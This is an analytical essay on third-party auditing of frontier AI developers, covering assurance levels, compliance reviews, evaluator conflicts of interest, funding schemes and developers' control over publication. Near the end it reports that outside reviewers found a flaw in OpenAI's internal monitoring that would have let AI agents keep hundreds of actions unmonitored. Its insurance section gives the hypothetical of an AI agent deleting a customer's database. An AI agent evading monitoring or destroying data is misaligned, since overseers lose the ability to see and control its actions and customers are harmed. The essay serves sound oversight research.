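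The levels are only sketches, and few arrangements of late 2026 match one in every respect, so placing them on this scale takes some interpretation. METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5, with ten business days of API access, looks like AAL-1 or slightly less. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research speed was closer to AAL-2 in its length, documents and interviews. But METR depended heavily on data Anthropic had produced, whereas an AAL-2 auditor would reproduce a sample of the company's tests.

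METR's embedded team at Anthropic has access that approaches AAL-2. Embedding is also a feature of the higher levels, where Brundage and colleagues suggest it as a way to monitor a company continuously. The arrangement falls short of AAL-3 because METR can't see some of Anthropic's information, including customer data. To check the claim about the filter, for example, METR would at least need records of which requests the filter had read, even if it never saw the requests themselves. Access alone doesn't provide assurance, and the team's work can't be assigned a level until it publishes a conclusion.

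Arrangements at other developers were less clear. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that nobody had settled how embedded evaluators would be funded, how much they would see or whom they would report to. OpenAI said it was still finalising its contracts with assessors.

Secrecy is now a slightly smaller obstacle to the higher levels of assurance. In August, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that protects data even while the computer is using it. Both sides approved the code before the encrypted test questions and model weights went in, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The enclave kept both confidential during the run, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade its results. The earlier trials that Brundage and colleagues knew of used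 only small models that weren't in commercial use. This kind of test doesn't help with completeness, because an auditor still can't tell from it what other models the company is running.

### Holding a company to its own framework

An audit in the strict sense needs a standard, and the field hasn't agreed on one. Brundage and colleagues say that existing laws generally require a developer to have a safety policy but contain few rules about its substance. A month later, one of their co-authors, Dean Ball, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that there were no safety or security standards for frontier models. He opposed imposing any yet because he doubted that policymakers could design them. In the autumn, California's governor asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should define an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public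 Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Until there is a common standard, an outsider can check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) explain how in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Homewood works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and Brundage is a co-author. They call this a review because "audit" usually implies a more formal process and a higher level of assurance. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to such reviews when the paper came out in May 2025.

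A compliance review does not assess whether the framework is adequate. If the framework requires a filter against biological misuse once a model reaches some threshold, the reviewer checks that the company installed the filter in time, but not whether it works.

Vague commitments make even this difficult. Anthropic's framework at the time said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions, so it would comply whether or not it consulted anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies replace such clauses with ones that state when they must act. They also suggest breaking the framework into controls, which are specific actions that a reviewer can confirm were taken or find missing. They describe three versions of a review.

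| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company means to govern itself | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also technical systems and evidence of what staff do in practice |
| Yardstick | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
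| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Pairing the firms makes sense because accountants know how to check compliance but know little about frontier AI, while evaluators such as METR know frontier AI but know little about checking compliance. The minimalist version would be almost useless to the public, since a company could fail the review, announce that it had taken place and release its next model on schedule. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees the same problem in outside testing generally, saying that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary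 suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The two stronger versions would at least require a delay after a failure, but in a voluntary review the company itself would have to enforce it.

Reviewers also depend on staff who are willing to talk. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation or would profit from a launch. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, a reviewer interviewing OpenAI's staff that month should have expected cautious answers.

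### Checklists and expiry dates

Controls make a review easier to carry out but also easier to game. If the control is that every request must have a filter record, a company can pass with a filter that blocks nothing. To address this danger, Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the goals of an audit but leaving auditors free to choose their methods, widen the scope when they find something odd, and attack safeguards as a hostile user would. They acknowledge that when auditors rely more on judgement, their results are harder to compare and a company has more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

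A conclusion can also be correct when the auditor signs it and wrong a few weeks later. Suppose a company changes its systems three times a week, and each change has a 2% chance of invalidating the audit's conclusion. After 12 weeks, the chance that the conclusion still holds is 0.98³⁶, or about 48%. These figures are invented, but many small updates can invalidate an audit's conclusion even if each one is probably harmless.

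Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company's work as often as the speed of its changes requires. Auditors would examine the company's safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happened, and use software to monitor the model's everyday behaviour. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings. If one of them changed significantly, the certificate would automatically be suspended or drop to a lower level until the auditor had done another review.

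There is reportedly no consensus yet on which changes are significant enough to trigger a review. If every update triggers one, the certificate will nearly always be under review, but if only new models do, a weakened filter could go unnoticed for months. The 12-month interval in the stronger compliance reviews seems reasonable for reviewing a company's management but much too long for its release decisions.

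### Separate testers and judges

Buck Shlegeris classifies the assurance-level framework as both fact generation and evidence analysis, and GovAI's compliance reviews as evidence analysis only. If he is right that these jobs need different skills, GovAI's proposal is simpler, because a compliance reviewer can analyze test results without being able to produce them.

Brundage and colleagues partly answer this objection by having a lead auditor hire specialists in areas such as biology or security and take responsibility for the overall conclusion. This deals with the shortage of skills, but the lead auditor would still be judging evidence from testers it had chosen, and might hesitate to call their work poor. The arrangement would be sounder if someone else appointed the testers, or if a second auditor reviewed how the lead had used their results. Separating auditing from testing completely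 would go too far, though, because an auditor would be unable to reproduce the company's results if it couldn't run any tests itself.

A common scale also makes developers easier to compare, which Shlegeris thinks can discourage them from sharing information. The assurance levels could also be misread, because they grade the audit and not the company. A company with an AAL-2 audit isn't necessarily safer than one with an AAL-1 audit, though it may be tempted to imply that it is.

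### Who would audit the auditors

To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body that would set standards for auditors, accredit them, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. Governments would approve its standards. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. A non-profit could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete for staff with the industry it oversees. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could have a say in appointing them. California took a smaller step in September 2026, when its governor signed laws that create standards for verification organisations and a registry of evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

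The body could inspect an auditor's work by giving a second auditor the same access and having it repeat the audit. If competent auditors often reached different conclusions about the same company, readers would know not to put much weight on any one audit.

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, doubts that official approval would keep auditors strict. Credit rating agencies also had government certification before the 2008 financial crash, but if one refused to give a bank's package of loans the top rating, the bank went to a competitor. The penalties came years later and were too small to threaten the agencies' survival. Scholl criticises a different proposal, in which developers choose among licensed verification organisations and get some protection from liability in return. But his argument applies to any system in which the developer picks its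 auditor, whatever the level of assurance.

An oversight body could answer part of this objection by inspecting audits within months, before a lenient auditor had profited from years of extra business. It would also have to be willing to put a bad auditor out of business. Scholl points out that governments have avoided doing this to large accounting firms because they worry about leaving too few. Frontier AI has far fewer qualified auditors than finance does. Brundage and colleagues want to train academic researchers for the work. Until such programmes produce enough new auditors, a threat to withdraw accreditation from one of the few experienced ones wouldn't be very credible.

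## Payment, commercial ties and reviewing one's own work

If a developer can choose its auditor, it can pick a lenient one, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Fees are the most obvious source of this pressure, but an evaluator may also have other business with the developer, own shares in it, hope for a job there or need access that only the developer can grant. It may also have helped make what it is evaluating. Any of these can bias a report even if the evaluator does not lie.

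### How evaluators come to depend on developers

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many evaluators are small and may rely on regular contracts from a single AI company. An evaluator with 20 equal customers loses only 5% of its income if it offends one and that customer leaves. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an evaluator that specialises in these models can't spread its income that widely. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

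Other business with a client can influence an auditor more than the audit fee. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other services. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen didn't survive the scandal.

Shares are an awkward problem in AI evaluation because the people best able to test frontier models often used to work for the companies that make them. Many were paid partly in shares they can't sell for a certain period. An evaluator can keep such people off any work on their former employer, though in a small organisation this may exclude the person who knows most about that company.

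Moves from evaluator to developer create a different incentive. A tester who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to be agreeable now, and developers usually pay far better than nonprofits. US law addresses a similar problem in finance by barring an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. A similar pause for senior evaluators would be reasonable, but a long ban on all evaluators would make it harder to recruit testers.

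An evaluator that charges nothing may still need the developer's models, staff and records. Developers can also reward a good relationship. Anthropic told Reuters that it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports, according to The Indian Express. This is sensible because a new evaluator is more likely to reveal a secret by mistake, but it also means that a newcomer has to make a good impression before it can report freely.

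### When softening a report pays

Invented figures can illustrate the incentive to soften a report. Suppose an evaluator expects a developer to offer it $5 million of work over the next few years, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that work by 40 percentage points. Softening the report then protects $2 million of expected fees (0.4 × $5 million). If the public later found out, the evaluator would lose $10 million through a damaged reputation, cancelled contracts and legal costs.

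With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $1 million, so the evaluator comes out ahead by softening the report. At 30%, the expected loss is $3 million, which is more than it gains. It breaks even at 20%. A small evaluator may not have $10 million to lose, so the last column of the table shows the results for one that would go bankrupt after losing $3 million.

| Chance of exposure | Net gain from softening if exposure costs $10 million | Net gain if the evaluator has only $3 million to lose |
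|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.0 million | $1.7 million |
| 20% | Nothing | $1.4 million |
| 30% | A loss of $1.0 million | $1.1 million |

The small evaluator earns more by being honest only if the chance of dishonesty being exposed is greater than two thirds. Larger fines wouldn't change this, because the evaluator couldn't pay them.

Few evaluators would consciously do this calculation, and many would rather lose the money. But evaluators can usually soften a report without lying. They can change "serious" to "moderate", or move a finding from the summary to an appendix, and defend each change as a matter of judgement. Such edits are unlikely to be exposed, especially if the evidence is confidential.

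The calculation also suggests two remedies. A second evaluator can repeat some of the work, which raises the chance of exposure, or someone other than the developer can award future contracts, so that a harsh report no longer loses the evaluator business. A field experiment in India tested both together.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants with high pollution potential must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system over two years with 473 plants, randomly assigning about half to the new rules.

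Under these rules, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so neither the amount nor the next job depended on pleasing the plant. Technicians then did back-checks, returning to a random sample of plants to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, and technicians also checked readings at some of those plants to measure how much they actually polluted.

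Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks put the figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

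This is much stronger evidence than the Enron case, because the experiment compared similar plants under different rules. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. A developer that adopted only central payment couldn't count on the same result.

The experiment also had two advantages that AI evaluation mostly lacks. The first was that a technician could go back to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again. A second evaluator can rerun a capability test on an AI model if it gets the same version and settings, but no instrument measures whether "the risk is low" was correct. Back-checks would therefore work much better for test results than for reviews of a whole safety argument. The second advantage was that a regulator backed the system. AI developers can still refuse an evaluator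 they don't like. Random assignment also requires several evaluators who could each do the job, and for a test of laboratory biology there may be only two or three.

### Whether a test's builder can audit its results

Changing how evaluators are paid would not stop them from reviewing their own work. An evaluator's reputation is tied to the tests it builds, even if a central fund pays for them. The evaluator is also likely to repeat its mistakes. If a biologist left an important step out of a virology test because she thought it didn't matter, she will probably think so again when she reviews the developer's conclusion.

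In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed in response to Enron and other scandals, bars accounting firms from providing certain other services to a company while auditing its accounts. The banned services include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets and doing internal audits. Other services, such as tax advice, need advance approval from the audit committee of the company's board. Firms can still sell the banned services to companies they don't audit.

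Building a test for a developer is most like designing a financial information system, because in both cases the firm builds what produces the numbers it would later have to vouch for. If AI auditing followed the same rule as financial auditing, an evaluator could build tests for one developer and audit another, but it couldn't do both for the same company at the same time.

The comparison with financial auditing fails in several ways. A large company can usually find another accounting firm, but a developer may find few other people who understand a test of dangerous biology. A strict ban could therefore replace a conflicted expert with an independent reviewer who misses obvious flaws. A company's financial system produces most of the figures in its accounts, while a commissioned test may be one piece of evidence among many. In Anthropic's recent decisions on biological weapons, experts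 who worked directly with the model carried more weight than the automated tests.

Accountants audit against standards that other people wrote. In AI, the closest thing to a standard may be the test itself and the score it treats as notable, so anyone who built the test and reviews the results is also judging their own standard. Large American companies must also have their accounts audited by law, so a company barred from using one firm has to hire another, whereas an AI developer that lost its preferred auditor could go without an audit.

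The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also left an important conflict in place, because the audited company still pays for the audit. Independent board members, rather than managers, now hire the auditor. The Act is a limited model for AI because it mainly removed the conflict created by consulting work, whereas Gujarat's plants corrupted their auditors with audit fees alone.

A total ban on firms auditing developers for whom they have built tests is too strict for AI at the moment, but a firm that built a test shouldn't issue the conclusion on any claim that rests mainly on that test. It can supply the data, explain the method and answer questions. It can also audit the developer in an unrelated area if it discloses the earlier contract and doesn't depend on the developer for much of its income. Splitting the work between two teams in the same firm is a weaker solution, since both teams lose if the client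 leaves.

In the review of Anthropic's weapons chapter, SecureBio could judge the threat model and the experts' ratings, while someone else examined the virology and DNA tests that SecureBio helped to build. UK AISI or a university group might be able to do this. The second reviewer would need only a few weeks and a copy of the tests, much less than a full audit requires. If no other expert is available, SecureBio's opinion of its own tests is better than nothing, but SecureBio should state plainly in the review which parts cover those tests.

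Evaluators can have a conflict of interest in reviewing their own work even when they aren't selling anything. METR used its own time-horizon figures in reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, so it had a reason to believe in its measure even without a contract to protect. METR admitted that its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol weren't reliable, which suggests that an evaluator can overcome this conflict, but readers shouldn't have to depend on its willingness to do so.

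An evaluator can also end up reviewing its own work if it helps fix a problem. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for the first phase of its own embedded evaluations. Goodfire's researchers, who study what happens inside a model as it works, will help monitor and debug training, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful to OpenAI, but Goodfire would be judging its own repairs if it later assessed a model whose training it had helped to fix.

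Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire's founders value their independence. But a client that might make another offer still complicates the relationship, because the evaluator's owners could make far more from a sale than from contracts.

### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

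Anthropic (2025) announced in December that it and Accenture were forming a joint business group around Claude and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. Nine months after the announcement, Anthropic chose Faculty, an Accenture subsidiary, as its first embedded evaluator.

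Faculty has the skills to be a credible choice. Accenture says it has tested models for some of the leading AI companies and worked for governments and in defence and healthcare. Accenture is also too large to need the evaluation fee. It had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even if Anthropic's entire planned investment of $1 billion over five years went to Accenture, it would receive about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of revenue. A small nonprofit with one big customer would have much more reason to worry about losing the contract.

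Accenture's consulting business is the larger concern. It helps other companies adopt Claude, so a damaging report by Faculty could make those clients hesitate. This conflict would remain even if Anthropic stopped paying for the evaluation. Faculty's incentives may also differ from those of its parent company, because a contract that is trivial to Accenture could account for much of Faculty's work and its managers' success.

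Accenture has similar ties to OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. Accenture has less reason to favour Anthropic in particular, since its clients could switch to OpenAI's models, but the two partnerships give it a reason to want businesses to keep trusting frontier AI in general. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the evaluation agreement isn't exclusive, so Accenture may also evaluate other developers.

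It is also unclear how much of the promised investment will go to independent evaluation. Anthropic says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity "in this area", apparently meaning independent evaluation. In Accenture's announcement, the same sum is for "AI safety", which could cover a great deal of work unrelated to checking Anthropic. Neither description includes how much Anthropic will pay Faculty or whether the payments stop if Anthropic ends the arrangement early, which would be more useful than the $1 billion figure for judging Faculty's independence.

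Anthropic prefers pooled or government funding, but says it chose to pay Accenture directly because the work is urgent. This explanation is only partly convincing, because Anthropic could have put the same money into a trust and let independent trustees choose the evaluator, without waiting for a law or for its competitors. That would have taken longer than hiring a firm it already knew, but probably not very long compared with a five-year plan.

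### The evaluators' open letter

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The group included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Miles Brundage of AVERI. The document had more than 200 signatories by October, according to The Indian Express.

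The letter sets five conditions. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and open about their methods and access. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise, give evaluators access like that of their own highly privileged staff, and not retaliate against them for unflattering findings. Under the independence condition, a developer must not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make any payment depend on the evaluator's findings.

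Accenture seems to fail this test. The letter doesn't define "significant", but a joint business group with tens of thousands of trained staff would be hard to call insignificant. Anthropic's payment for the evaluation itself doesn't necessarily fail it, because the signatories don't rule out ordinary fees. They ask only that evaluators have funding they can count on even after an unflattering report. A fixed multi-year contract that the developer couldn't cancel might meet this condition, but one up for renewal every six months probably wouldn't.

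Allowing fees is a practical compromise, but the experiment in Gujarat suggests it's risky. Being chosen and paid by the plant was enough to lead auditors there to report false numbers, even without a consulting business.

The signatories signed in a personal capacity, but several work for organisations that carry out evaluations, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio. They have an interest too, because a rule against other commercial business would favour specialised nonprofits over a consulting firm like Accenture. That doesn't make the rule wrong, and Hinton and most of the academics have nothing obvious to gain from it, but evaluators shouldn't be the only people who define independence.

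The condition about several organisations may do more for independence than a stricter rule about fees. If three evaluators examine overlapping evidence and can publish their disagreements, a lenient one risks embarrassment when readers compare its findings with the others'. This raises the chance of exposure in the earlier calculation without anyone having to investigate the evaluator. It works only if the evaluators don't all depend on the same developer for their next contract.

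### Donations, free access and data sales

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, including from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, CNBC reports. It does accept free access to models and computing credits, which pay for using a model on the developer's servers. The credits save METR money it would otherwise have to raise, and it could not buy access to unreleased models.

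Donors have greatly increased METR's funding. In August 2026, METR announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months. CNBC reported that its contributions for all of 2024 totaled $13.6 million. The figures aren't quite comparable, since a commitment may be spread over several years. But METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, so it can probably afford to lose any one developer's computing credits.

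Losing access would harm METR far more. Its list of updates from March to early November 2026 includes eight evaluations, reviews or security exercises that focused on either Anthropic or OpenAI, six of them on Anthropic alone. If Anthropic ended the relationship, METR would lose much of the work it is now known for, even with $71 million from other funders.

Donations can also create ties to developers. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Both could be right, because money from an investor in Anthropic doesn't come from the company or its executives. Readers could judge an evaluator's independence more easily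 if it named its large donors and said whether each had a substantial stake in a developer.

Philanthropic funding may also bias an evaluator, but in the opposite direction from payment by developers. Donors who give because they fear AI might prefer alarming results, and an evaluator that keeps finding little to worry about could struggle to raise more money. METR's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very low risk suggests that METR can resist this pressure.

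Scale AI had a greater conflict of interest. Its main business was selling human-labelled training data to AI developers, and in early 2025 it also agreed to develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. According to Scale AI, developers could have it test their models in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and programming, then choose whether to share the results with the government. The company also presented the tests as a way for developers to find out what to improve before release.

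A company that tests models and also sells training data can profit from the weaknesses it finds. If a customer's model scored badly at mathematics, Scale could offer mathematical training data, and a better score the following year would make the data look effective. Scale may never have used its tests this way. But the government's involvement didn't remove the conflict, because Scale still ran the tests and developers were still its customers. The conflict became more serious in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Because a single transaction can end an evaluator's independence, any government agreement with an evaluator should let the government leave if the evaluator's ownership changes.

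Evaluators can also fund their growth with private investment. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform on tasks in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year, according to CNBC. The money makes Vals less dependent on developers for now, but its investors will eventually want a return. Its independence will then depend largely on whether it earns that return from developers or from the businesses that buy their models.

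### Pooled funds, levies, insurers and governments

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. A company that spent $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. Four companies spending within that range would together contribute between $40 million and $200 million a year, which could support several organisations the size of METR. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them.

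Evaluators would rotate after a set period and could report attempted interference through a protected channel. In Britain, an accounting firm can audit a listed company for at most 20 years, and the company must invite competing bids after ten. An AI evaluator would need a much shorter limit, since a developer's models and methods can change completely in two years.

A pool reduces an evaluator's dependence on any one developer. It does less to reduce dependence on developers as a group, because all of them might prefer a fund that doesn't ask difficult questions. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund and supply the first money. The Forum is a natural place to find contributors, but its members are the companies that the fund would investigate, so they shouldn't choose the people who run it. As long as contributions are voluntary, a large contributor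 can also threaten to leave.

Capital spending is also a poor basis for the contribution, because some developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which own the data centres and record the spending as their own. A developer could therefore train one of the world's most capable models and owe the fund relatively little. Spending on computing, whether rented or owned, would be a fairer measure.

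A compulsory levy would prevent companies from withdrawing their funding. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board collects much of its budget from listed companies according to their market value, so a company can't reduce its bill by complaining about an inspection. That money pays for supervising auditors, however, and companies still pay their own auditors. An AI levy could cover both supervision and audits, though this would require a law and a public body able to resist lobbying over the rate.

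Insurers could also pay for evaluations or require them. Germany's technical inspection associations, known as TÜV, began after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Insurers have a direct reason to want accurate inspections because they pay for accidents. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification would allow insurance markets to form around frontier AI. Koivula and Tlaie think lower premiums for well-tested developers could encourage them to pay for frequent assessments.

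This would probably work best for ordinary losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's database. It works less well for the catastrophes that dangerous-capability tests are about. If a policy paid at most $1 billion and an accident caused $50 billion of damage, the insurer would bear only 2% of the harm and have far too little reason to care about the rest. One flaw in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once, whereas boiler explosions are usually isolated accidents. And without clear liability for AI accidents, a developer may not need much insurance.

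Governments can pay for evaluations from taxes, as they do for UK AISI and CAISI, and they have more reason than an insurer to worry about losses on a national scale. But a government can cut an evaluator's budget after a change of leadership, or discourage findings that would hurt a company it sees as important in competition with China. Cost is another obstacle. Scale AI defended its role partly by arguing that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities that were unlikely to keep up with demand.

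Licensing evaluators, which several American lawmakers support, would change less than any of these. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes the idea, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depended on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence gives the evaluator something valuable to lose, but Scholl's objection about credit rating agencies still applies if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator.

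The best of these options is a compulsory levy whose administrators assign the evaluators and pay for a second team to repeat some of the work. It comes closest to the system that succeeded in Gujarat. Until a law creates one, a voluntary pool with trustees from outside the industry would be a clear improvement on direct payment, if contributors commit their money for several years and can't withdraw it after a bad report. Neither would give evaluators the right to enter a developer's offices or see its models, so even financially secure evaluators could still have to keep the developer happy to get access.

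## Who decides what is published

The agreement that gives an evaluator access to a developer's models usually also settles who controls the report. The terms range from complete secrecy to free publication. Developers have legitimate secrets, so some control is reasonable, but readers need to know how much control the developer had because it affects what they can conclude from a report and, even more, from the absence of one.

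### From secrecy to free publication

The strictest terms forbid publication. According to MINT Lab, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave and gave Google a confidential report, but the public got no safety score. Secrecy makes sense for test questions that a model could learn in training, material that could help someone build a weapon, and security holes that the developer hasn't fixed. UK AISI reports that even the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which argues for maximum transparency, would withhold hazardous datasets and details of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). These reasons for withholding details rarely justify withholding the conclusion that a model is dangerous.

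When a report describes an unfixed security hole, delaying publication is usually enough. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors included time to fix findings before publication. The company's November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also provides for disclosure periods. The delay needs a fixed end, though, or the developer can block a report by never finishing the repair.

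Under an approval rule, the evaluator writes the report and the developer decides whether it can be published. This protects details of unreleased products, including secrets that neither side thought to list in advance, and lets the developer correct errors. But the rule can be broad. In one of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, both the evaluator's own results and the terms of the contract count as OpenAI's confidential information. Unreleased "versions and snapshots" of a model count as non-public, so results from an early snapshot could presumably stay confidential after a later one is released. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then few people may still be using the model.

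The edits developers request can be small. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI's review led to one material change in its account of the gpt-oss work. METR had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had followed up on a recommendation for clearer criteria about its risk thresholds. OpenAI treats such drafts as confidential, so METR removed the comparison. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some evidence of the recommendation's effect.

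A developer with only a right of redaction can remove passages from the report but can't stop its publication. The contract can limit redactions to named categories, such as trade secrets, customer data or ways to bypass the company's security. How much this limits the developer depends on how broad the categories are and whether the evaluator is allowed to say that passages were removed.

METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026 but could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61 pages and the public got a broad summary. One of the flaws would have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Publishing how to exploit it before OpenAI had fixed it would have been reckless. OpenAI says it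 has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, which weakens the case for secrecy, although METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

Other agreements let the evaluator publicly dispute a redaction, as in the upper two of Anthropic's three tiers. These agreements protect the same secrets, because an evaluator can say that a redaction was unjustified without revealing what the passage said. They also give the developer a reason not to redact something merely because it is embarrassing.

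With free publication, the evaluator alone decides what to publish and must use its own judgement to withhold hazardous details. This is normal for tests of public models, where the developer has shared no secrets. A Future of Life Institute survey of AI companies (2025) included a less common option, in which the developer commits in advance to print an independently written report, without redactions, in the document it publishes with the model. Readers of the developer's own results would then find any unfavourable findings in the same document.

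### What silence tells a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious problem. An evaluator detects 80% of such problems and never raises a false alarm. Some time later, no adverse finding has appeared.

If the evaluator can publish freely, there are two possible explanations. Either the model has no serious problem, which had an 80% chance, or it has one that the evaluator missed, which had a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2). The chance of a problem is now

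0.04 / (0.04 + 0.80), or about 5%.

Now suppose the developer blocks three quarters of adverse reports. The evaluator finds a problem in 16% of cases, and the developer keeps 12% from the public. Silence now covers those cases too, so the chance of a problem is

(0.04 + 0.12) / (0.04 + 0.12 + 0.80), or about 17%.

The evaluator did the same work, but blocking removes most of its value to the reader. A reader who doesn't know about the blocking will still believe the 5% figure. Better testing would hardly help. If the evaluator detected every problem but the developer still blocked three quarters of the reports, the absence of a report would lower the chance of a problem only to about 16%.

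The right to disclose redactions can restore much of the lost information. Suppose the developer still blocks three quarters of adverse findings, but the evaluator always says when the developer has removed something. A notice doesn't prove there was a problem, because in practice the developer also removes trade secrets, say in half of the cases with no adverse finding.

| What the reader knows | Chance of a serious problem |
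|---|---|
| The evaluator publishes freely and has reported no problem | 5% |
| The developer blocks three quarters of adverse reports, and none has appeared | 17% |
| The developer blocks all adverse reports | 20% |
| The evaluator has to disclose redactions, and has reported neither a problem nor a redaction | 5% |
| The evaluator has reported no problem but says the developer removed something | 26% |

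A notice raises the reader's estimate only from 20% to 26%, because most redactions in this example are innocent. An evaluator therefore also needs the right to say whether the missing passages affect its conclusions. METR's materiality criterion addresses this question.

Real evaluators do raise false alarms, but a developer that claims to block only mistaken reports could instead publish a reply alongside them. Another simplification is that readers know a test took place. In METR's spring pilot, companies could leave without public notice, so nobody outside would have known to expect a finding. If an evaluator announces its work in advance, readers will at least notice when the report doesn't arrive.

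### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, both Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed editorial freedom for evaluators. In October, Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that the two companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports could reveal trade secrets. According to these sources, both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

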